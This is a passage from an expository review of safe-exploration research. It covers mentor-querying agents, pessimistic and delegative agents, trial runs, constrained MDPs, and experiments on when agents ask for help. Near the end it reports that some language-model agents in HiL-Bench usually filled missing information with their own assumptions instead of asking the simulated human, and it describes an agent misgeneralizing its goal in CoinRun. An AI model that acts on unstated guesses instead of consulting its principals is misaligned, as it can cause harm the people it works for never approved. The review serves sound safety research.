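Whoever deploys the agent can avoid the problem by setting T to an upper limit on the length of the run. The bound on safety regret for the full run then also holds if the run ends early, but the agent may ask the mentor far more often than a short run would justify. For n = 1 and a limit of 100 million steps, the distance threshold is 0.0001. If the run ended after 10,000 steps, the agent could have found nearly every state unfamiliar and asked almost every time.

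## Other assumptions that make irreversible mistakes manageable

Other researchers let the agent learn how its environment works, which the agent in the two Berkeley papers never does. Some of these agents can outperform their mentors, but they need a different kind of prior knowledge.

### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current state, so even an agent stuck in Hell can meet this weak standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that it is still too dangerous to aim for if the environment could be anything a computer program can simulate.

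Suppose the agent has pressed a button 50 times and gained nothing. Some computable environment would have looked the same so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever after the 51st press. An agent that never presses the button again fails in that environment. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the agent must therefore press again, and the same argument applies after the 51st press. The agent therefore tries every behaviour infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If some behaviour has even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it.

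The theorem states that the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning unable to destroy itself. It assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one might have no reason to try anything else.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues therefore aim for the mentor's performance instead of the best possible performance. Their agent, Mentee, starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and each possible mentor policy. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens.

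Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for the next few steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Mentee's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn from the same situation.

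Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it. The mentor avoided traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee had one advantage in this test, because its prior over mentors consisted of policies that choose at random among some of the four directions in each cell, which is how the real mentor behaved.

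Mentee has no general safety guarantee. The mentor makes its exploration safe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. The reward guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current situation, even if that is a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a guarantee about the agent's choices. Their agent selects possible worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across those worlds.

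For example, suppose three worlds have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A shortcut would earn 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, while the usual road would earn 0.5 in the first two and at least 0.4 in the third. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two worlds and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and takes the usual road.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples a world and a mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

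The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event, for example flooding a reactor hall, and imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. If the twin has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million and 1 − β is one in a hundred million, the bound is 1%. It covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long, and the designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

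The proof has three steps:

1. Until the event happens, the real world and its twin predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other.
2. As long as the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the agent must include it among the worlds it considers. Causing the event would earn nothing in the twin, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.
3. The guarantee can therefore fail only if misleading evidence reduces the twin's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred million. A standard result, Doob's martingale inequality, implies that the real world's probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling by a factor of 100, and the twin's probability falls with it.

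The theorem requires that the set of possible worlds contain both the real world and the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and by restricting the theorem to events that such a program can recognize. They also note that letting the mentor choose every action at first could greatly raise the real world's probability.

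The protection is broad but has gaps. Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer applies to it, so if the mentor makes a mistake once, the agent is no longer protected against repeating it. The theorem also covers only events that an action completes. A crash that follows an action only by chance has to be described indirectly, for example as "taking an action with more than a 1% risk of a crash". An agent that never does this could still take a 0.1% risk thousands of times. Plaut and colleagues' bound on total regret covers such accumulated risks, at least relative to the mentor's.

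Cohen and Hutter also prove that the chance that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero and that the agent's expected reward from its current situation eventually reaches at least the mentor's. They give no rate for either result. Computing the agent's beliefs is feasible only for very simple sets of worlds, so they present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Inferring safety from an advisor's habits

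In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved explicit rates by assuming finitely many states and a finite list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, behaves.

In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. An advisor who chooses at random among ten safe actions, one of which is optimal, meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1.

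The agent can therefore treat an action as safe if the advisor might take it. It periodically samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor.

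Suppose a mining robot has two hypotheses about a new tunnel. Under the first, the new tunnel is a trap and the advisor always uses the old one. Under the second, the new tunnel is safe and more productive, and the advisor uses it 10% of the time. When the robot samples the second hypothesis, its best action is to enter the new tunnel, but it delegates to the advisor because the tunnel is a trap under the first hypothesis.

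If the advisor enters the new tunnel, the robot can rule out the first hypothesis. It can then use the new tunnel every time and earn more than its advisor. If the advisor takes the old tunnel, the odds of the second hypothesis fall by 10%. Starting from even odds, 44 such choices reduce the second hypothesis's probability below 1%, and a robot with a 1% threshold then discards it. A smaller ε would require more delegation, because the advisor would reveal good actions less often.

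Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. The published algorithm can also allow an action the agent has never seen the mentor take, if the agent's hypotheses already agree that the mentor would sometimes take it.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy rather than the advisor's. Rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, so roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Total regret grows at most like H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most like H^(1/4). If H is a million and all other factors are set to 1, this gives a regret of about 31,600 and 32 delegations. With the same simplification, the JMLR algorithm for states described by one number has the same regret over a million steps but makes about 31,600 queries.

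The omitted factors are large, though. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's regret bound is below the largest possible regret only if H exceeds about 46 million, even with the unspecified constant set to 1 and the term for the loss from recoverable mistakes at its minimum. This threshold grows like N⁶. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so the designer has to choose the effective horizon in advance, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent needs T.

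The regret bound in Kosoy's theorem depends on the number of hypotheses, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work. The number of states may still affect the bound indirectly, because a larger environment usually requires more hypotheses.

### Trial runs

An agent does not need advice if it can see the consequences of an action before committing to it. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it chooses. In Heaven or Hell, one trial run of action 1 would show where it leads.

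This help requires someone or something that can run the agent's policy from its current state without causing real harm, such as an accurate simulator. Each trial run must also last long enough for the harm to appear. The help doesn't require a mentor who knows how to act well.

Maillard and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T in a large class of multichain MDPs, while the total number of steps in the trial runs grows only like log T. With constants set to 1, a million real steps would give a regret of 1,000 and require about 14 trial steps. These rates are much better than those of the mentor algorithms, but they leave out the factor γ* discussed earlier. Plaut and colleagues point out that this factor makes the bounds linear in T in the worst case. The method also assumes finitely many states.

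An agent might instead look for signs of irreversibility in its own records. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and co-authors that uses the order of events to infer which states the agent can return to. If state A always comes before state B, there is probably no way back from B to A. The method has no regret guarantee, and it can detect a trap only if some agent has already fallen into it.

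### Starting from a safe policy

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes a reward while keeping a cost below a limit. Some researchers assume that the agent knows the constraint exactly, so it knows from the start which actions are catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues single out two algorithms, one by Liu and co-authors (2021) and one by Stradi and co-authors (2024), that satisfy constraints the agent doesn't know at first. Both assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, observes the costs and returns to a starting state at regular intervals.

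"Strictly safe" means the policy's cost is below the limit, which leaves room to experiment. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per episode, the safe policy costs 0.04, and an untested policy might cost as much as 1. If the agent uses the untested policy in a fraction p of episodes, its average cost is at most 0.04(1 − p) + p, which stays within the limit for p up to 6.25%. If the safe policy cost exactly 0.1, the agent could not try the untested policy with this method.

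This works well when costs are things like wear on a machine. If a cost of 1 represents a death, a limit of 0.1 permits one death in every ten episodes. Setting the limit to zero would leave no slack, because costs can't be negative. A designer could choose a tiny positive limit instead, but would then need a policy already safer than that limit requires, and the agent would have to experiment very rarely.

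Another option is to plan for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error. Cohen and Hutter object that the agent would need to know roughly what the transition probabilities are everywhere, and that it could learn this only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### Rehearsing rare disasters

An earlier proposal allows catastrophes during training, where they do no harm. It treats each candidate policy as one option in a multi-armed bandit. During exploration, the learner can choose catastrophic options because the situations are simulated, or because human overseers only evaluate the choices. The learner must then select a single policy to deploy, and that policy must almost always avoid catastrophe.

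Testing policies in ordinary situations is slow when disasters are rare. If a policy fails only in situations that arise one time in a million, the learner needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it instead draws its tests from a distribution in which those situations arise one time in ten, it needs only 29.

Such tests make disasters look far too common, so the learner scales each failure down according to how much more often that situation arises in testing than it would in deployment. The learner also caps the penalty for a single failure. Without the cap, a penalty suited to a one-in-a-million risk tolerance could be as high as a million, and a few unlucky tests could outweigh all the learner's other evidence about a policy.

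The guarantee requires a good guess about where the dangers are. For every candidate policy, the test distribution must give each situation where the policy causes catastrophe at least some fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of that situation's actual share of the policy's catastrophes. If the designers give an unforeseen danger no weight, no such fraction exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner must also know how often different situations arise in deployment, and at least one candidate policy must never cause a catastrophe.

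### A list of worlds or a measure of distance

The table compares the methods, with the distance-based agent of Plaut and colleagues in the first row.

| Method | What the agent must know | Help | Guarantee | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based agent | Policy class, distances between states, horizon | Mentor's actions | Nearly the mentor's safety and reward | Bounds worsen quickly with more numbers per state |
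| Mentee | Prior that includes the real environment and mentor | Mentor's actions | Eventually at least the mentor's reward from its current situation | No safety guarantee when acting alone |
| Pessimistic agent | Prior that also includes the zero-reward twins | Mentor's actions | As for Mentee, plus a small lifetime risk of causing a given new event | Usually impossible to compute |
| Delegative agent | Finite list of hypotheses, effective horizon | Actions of a safe advisor | Nearly optimal reward | Bounds worsen quickly with more hypotheses |
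| Trial runs | Finite set of states | Rollouts of the agent's own policies | Regret of order √T in many environments | Linear regret in the worst case |
| Constrained MDP | Strictly safe policy | Resets and observed costs | Constraints satisfied during learning | Fits poorly when one failure is fatal |
| Rehearsal | Frequency of situations, rough location of dangers | Harmless tests | Probably a good policy that avoids catastrophe | Misses dangers that nobody anticipated |

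All four methods that use a mentor or advisor need a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The distance-based agent needs this list only for the mentor's policy, but the other three also need one for the environment. The list of environments can become enormous. If ten unknown quantities describe an environment and each has ten possible values, the list has 10 billion hypotheses. Kosoy's regret bound would then be useless for effective horizons shorter than about 10^60 steps, even if every other factor in the bound were 1.

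The distance-based bounds deteriorate similarly when ten numbers describe each state, but the two problems needn't occur together. A factory robot might receive detailed camera images and not know only which of five doors leads to a shaft. Five hypotheses would cover that environment, while distances between images could be nearly useless. A distance-based agent seems more promising in a clinic where three test results describe each patient well enough to compare cases, but nobody could list every way the disease might develop.

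Knowledge of the environment also lets Kosoy's agent outperform its advisor, but only if the advisor's choices vary. The advisor must take an optimal action with positive probability in every state, so if they always take the same action in a given state, that action must be optimal. Plaut and colleagues' mentor always takes the same action in a given state and may be suboptimal, so Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover every mentor that theirs does.

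Something similar is true of the pessimistic agent. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. But they prove that, as the level of pessimism β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the limits can identify such actions. If the mentor always acts the same way in a given situation, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly copy the mentor.

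## What separates the theorems from a working system

The distance-based agent needs no model of its environment, but it is still hard to build. Plaut and colleagues write in their JMLR paper that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they name most of the obstacles.

The earlier run has a million steps, two actions, L = 1, a policy class of Littlestone dimension 1, and states that are each one number between 0 and 1. With the JMLR settings, the distance threshold ε is 0.001, the agent makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, and its safety regret is at most about 0.03.

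### One wrong distance

The limit on the cost of a mistake, which is L × ε or 0.001 in this example, depends entirely on measuring distances correctly.

Suppose the agent estimates distances with a trained detector, which returns 0.0005 for a state that is actually 0.8 from the nearest matching query. Because the estimate is so low, the agent follows its own proposal. If the proposal is wrong, the loss can be as high as 0.8, about 25 times the limit for the entire run. If L were 2, local generalization would set no limit, and the action could be certain to cause a catastrophe.

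In their first paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that the distance could come from an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is. They note that many such detectors exist. The JMLR paper is more cautious and compares the need for exact distances to the need for a perfect detector. Building one remains a major open problem, and the paper leaves a more realistic model of detection to future work.

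The paper doesn't calculate how good a detector must be, but its proof suggests an answer. Suppose the detector misses each unfamiliar state with probability δ, whatever the agent proposes there. The bound on the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the distance test, and a mistake in a missed state costs at most 1. Therefore

safety regret ≤ (expected mistakes) × (Lε + δ).

The table evaluates this bound for two horizons, with the JMLR settings for each.

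| Miss rate, δ | Regret bound, 1 million steps | Regret bound, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 1.01 |

The longer run has a lower bound than the shorter one if the detector is perfect, but a higher bound if the detector's miss rate is 0.1%. This is because the number of mistakes grows with the horizon while the miss rate stays the same. Subconstant regret would require the miss rate to shrink faster than the number of mistakes grows.

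Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to the learner's mistakes. An adversary could present only the states that the detector misses, which would make the detector's average miss rate irrelevant. Without an adversary, a strange state might still cause both a mistake by the learner and a miss by the detector.

Errors are much less harmful if every measured distance is within a factor of 2 of the true one. The loss per mistake is then at most 2Lε, so the regret still goes to zero. The packing argument has to use half the distance, which multiplies the bound on queries about unfamiliar states by 2ⁿ, where n is how many numbers describe a state. The bound doubles if n is 1 and grows 1,024-fold if n is 10. The detector can therefore be imperfect, but it must never classify a distant state as near.

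False alarms only add queries, but they can still violate the theorem's guarantee that the query rate approaches zero. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar states, the agent makes up to 10,000 unnecessary queries per million steps, and its query rate stays near 1% however long it runs.

### Too many policies to list

The learner needs a lot of computation because it keeps a weight for every policy in the cover. According to the first paper, the running time is at least the size of the cover times the number of steps, plus the time to compute the cover.

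For σ-smooth states, the concrete algorithm in the JMLR paper uses a fine cover, in which each policy's stand-in disagrees with it on at most a fraction 1/T of inputs. For VC dimension 2 and a million steps, the bound on the cover's size is (41 × 1,000,000)², or about 1.7 × 10^15 policies. A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would need about 53,000 years for the run, compared with about five years using the first paper's coarser cover.

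These figures use a general upper bound, and some classes can have smaller covers. For example, policies that take action 1 inside a single interval need about 5 × 10^11 stand-ins, but these would still take the same computer about 16 years.

Plaut and colleagues point to techniques that avoid building the cover explicitly, such as those of Block and co-authors (2022). Their reductions should make these techniques easy to adopt, because the distance test can be added to other learners. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, Littlestone's own algorithm also works without a cover, but it must compare the dimensions of two groups of policies at every step, which can also be difficult.

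A faster learner would not solve the problem for most modern agents, which are neural networks. A network's VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as its number of adjustable weights. If the dimension is a million, the JMLR bound allows more mistakes than the million-step run has steps. A network may learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem provides no evidence that it will.

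### What old records could save

Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds on queries and reward are only barely sublinear when n, the number of values describing each state, is large. If every factor except the power of T, the number of steps, is set to 1, the bound on the share of steps with a query falls to 10% after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 steps for n = 1 and 10^22 for n = 10. At a thousand steps per second, 10^22 steps would take about 300 billion years.

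Part of the problem, they write, is that the agent learns only from its own queries. An initial data set would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could improve the bounds considerably. For example, a log of a human driver's decisions could give the agent examples to learn from before its first trip.

In the million-step example, adding a log without changing the settings would eliminate only about 2,000 queries, the ones made in unfamiliar states where the agent's proposal was right. The agent would still make about 31,600 random queries.

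The designer can reduce the number of queries much further by using the log to justify a smaller distance threshold. Suppose that, for every state the agent will meet, the log contains a state within 0.00001 where the mentor took the same action. The designer sets ε to 0.00001 and reduces the random queries to 1,000. The agent now makes up to 1,000 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.00001 to the safety regret, for a total of at most 0.01. Total queries fall from about 33,700 to at most 2,000. This calculation extends the paper's bounds to a case the paper only proposes.

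Such a log needs at least 50,000 records to cover the range from 0 to 1. In ten dimensions, covering the unit cube takes at least 4 billion records, even with a threshold of 0.1. Offline data therefore helps most when the agent's states occupy a small part of the space, as they might for a delivery vehicle that drives the same few streets every day. The records must also come from the mentor's policy. A log that mixes cautious and reckless drivers could lead the agent to treat a reckless driver's action as the mentor's advice.

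### Late answers and hidden states

In the model, the mentor answers every query before the agent acts. For the car whose mentor brakes 50 metres from an obstacle, L is 0.05 per metre. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 5 metres during a quarter-second delay, so the answer applies to a state the car has already left. Local generalization then permits a loss of 0.25. During a two-second delay the car travels 40 metres, and the assumption no longer limits the loss.

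A designer can often provide a safe way to wait, such as slowing down, though this helps a car more than an aircraft. The theorem doesn't include such an action.

A mentor who doesn't answer creates the same danger as an agent that fails to recognize an unfamiliar state. If the mentor leaves 1% of queries unanswered and the agent then follows its own proposal, the million-step bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.35. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. If a hospital replaces the surgeon who supervises a robot, the robot still has the old surgeon's answers stored and may rely on them where the new surgeon would act differently.

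The JMLR paper offers no remedy for delays or changes of policy. Plaut and colleagues want to study cautious learning without a mentor, and they suggest that an agent could learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, just as someone who has had serious food poisoning may become more careful about food. The present model can't represent this because the agent learns nothing from the consequences of its actions.

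The agent must also observe the full state. Suppose the boiler's mentor sees pressure and temperature, but the agent sees only pressure. At a pressure of 0.4, the mentor runs the boiler when it is cool and vents it when it is hot. The agent asks once while the boiler is cool and stores "run at 0.4". If the pressure is 0.4 again when the boiler is hot, the distance to the stored query is zero, so the agent may run the boiler without asking, however dangerous that is.

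A better distance measure can't fix this, because the agent's two observations are identical. The mentor also appears inconsistent to the agent, which the theorem doesn't allow. Plaut and colleagues call full observation a standard but limiting assumption that future work could relax.

### The coin in the wrong place

Experiments with trained agents began with the simpler question of whether an agent notices that it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. During testing, it was in a random place, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during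 training.

Trinh and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a second agent on the test levels to serve as the mentor. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. They ran each experiment on 1,000 generated levels.

They first tried five rules based on how uncertain the agent was about its action:

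- Two rules used the agent's most likely action, and asked if its probability or its logit (the network's raw score for the action) was low.
- Two rules applied the same tests to the action the agent had actually drawn.
- The fifth rule asked if the entropy was high, which means that the agent spread its probability over many actions.

The thresholds came from training. For example, the agent might ask the mentor for help when its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. This made it ask on about 20% of test steps.

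All five rules improved on acting alone, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a neural network to map normal observations into a small sphere and treats observations far from its centre as unusual. It was barely better than the five rules when applied to raw images. It was clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the images, and it made the agent request help throughout the level, but these requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

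Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random. When agents asked equally often, random requests did significantly better than the five uncertainty rules and about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests did well because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two more policies for when to ask the mentor, this time directly on the test levels, which a real designer usually couldn't do. Both did much better than every other method, and even better than the mentor acting alone. The policy given raw images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges instead,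 where the coin often was.

Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin. This is plausible, though asking for help near ledges might have been a good strategy even if the representation had included it. Testing whether a simple classifier could find the coin in the representation would settle the point more directly.

If they are right, two scenes that differ only in the coin's position could be almost the same distance from every stored query in that representation. A familiarity test based on it would then miss the difference that matters, and the theorem's limit on losses would no longer hold.

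Otherwise, the study tests only the general idea of asking for help. The agent doesn't learn from the mentor's answers or compare new states with stored queries, and it gets a fresh level after each failure. These fresh starts also explain why random asking can look so good. If one step is fatal and the agent asks on a random 10% of steps, it has a 90% chance of facing the fatal step without help. The theorem's algorithm also asks at random, but only to train its learner.

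### Nineteen environments, no reliable rule

The same four researchers extended the work to 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robotic manipulation tasks. The benchmark in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) pairs a novice that has mastered its training tasks with an expert trained or programmed for the test tasks. At each step, the novice must decide whether to act itself or let the expert act, and it never interacts with the expert before the test.

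Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step where the expert acts. The right penalty depends on the application, so they score each method across a range of penalties. At the top of the range, an agent that always defers earns about zero on average.

Their main technical contribution is a way to choose an asking rule without access to the expert or the test tasks. They train a deliberately weak copy of the novice and let the real novice act as its expert on the training tasks. In the test, they use the rule that worked best for this pair.

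The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 asking policies. Methods selected by rehearsal with the weak novice performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. But the researchers had excluded environments where they couldn't make the weak novice resemble the real one closely enough, and rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those. The result therefore overstates how often rehearsal would help on a new task.

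No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Rules based on the novice's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This is some evidence against using a standard detector as the theorem's distance test, although it doesn't rule out other detectors.

Danesh and colleagues also investigated why the methods fell short. Choosing among the same candidate rules with perfect knowledge of the test helped little in most environments, but replacing the rules with policies trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 environments. They conclude that the candidate rules, most of which compare one score with one threshold, are too simple.

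The theorem's distance test also compares one number with a threshold, but that number depends on the mentor's earlier answers. The novice in the benchmark had no earlier answers, so none of the candidate rules could use them. The benchmark therefore adds to the evidence about asking for help but does not test local generalization. Its experts are also simulated, the penalty for a query is fixed within each test, and every task restarts.

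### Language models that guess

Language-model agents can quit or ask in plain words. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues (2025) studied quitting with 12 models in 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or controlling a smart lock. Each task left out information the agent needed to act safely.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared a standard prompt with two others. One mentioned that the agent could quit at any time. The other required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

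Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, while the requirement raised it by 0.40. The requirement's average gain was 0.64 for proprietary models and about 0.15 for open-weight ones. Claude 4 Sonnet improved the most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter prompt, and its score fell slightly.

Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to agents quitting tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-4o's score fell more, from 1.16 to 0.85.

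These results support the idea that an agent can avoid harm by recognizing when not to act. They don't test the theorem, because an agent that quits gets no answer from a mentor and cannot finish the task. Quitting resembles the safe option in Heaven or Hell, which avoids disaster but gives up the reward.

In 2026, researchers released benchmarks that directly test this kind of judgment, including *AgentAbstain*, which tests whether agents abstain from acting when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to requests for help. It contains 300 programming and database tasks from which annotators removed or obscured necessary information. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agent can question a simulated human, a language model that reveals a missing fact only if the question targets it.

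Each task has three to five such gaps, and most become apparent only as the agent works. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not inspect the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

The next table shows how often four models solved the tasks within three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
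|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 38% and 12%, for the best results when models must ask. Either way, the models could do most of the work but usually failed to get the information they needed. The two GPT models asked about at most 27% of the gaps and usually filled the rest with their own assumptions.

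An agent must resolve every gap to solve a task, so its chance of success is closer to the product of its chances on each gap than to their average. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four 14% of the time.

HiL-Bench doesn't test the theorem's assumptions. Its simulated human provides facts instead of actions, and a failed task does no permanent harm. The agent also can't observe the missing facts, whereas the theorem assumes that it observes the whole situation. If anything, the benchmark measures how well agents cope when that assumption fails.

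Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking about more of the gaps while wasting fewer questions. It became better at asking and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and databases. But this training does not bound how often the model will still miss a gap, and a safety guarantee for a long run would need that kind of bound.
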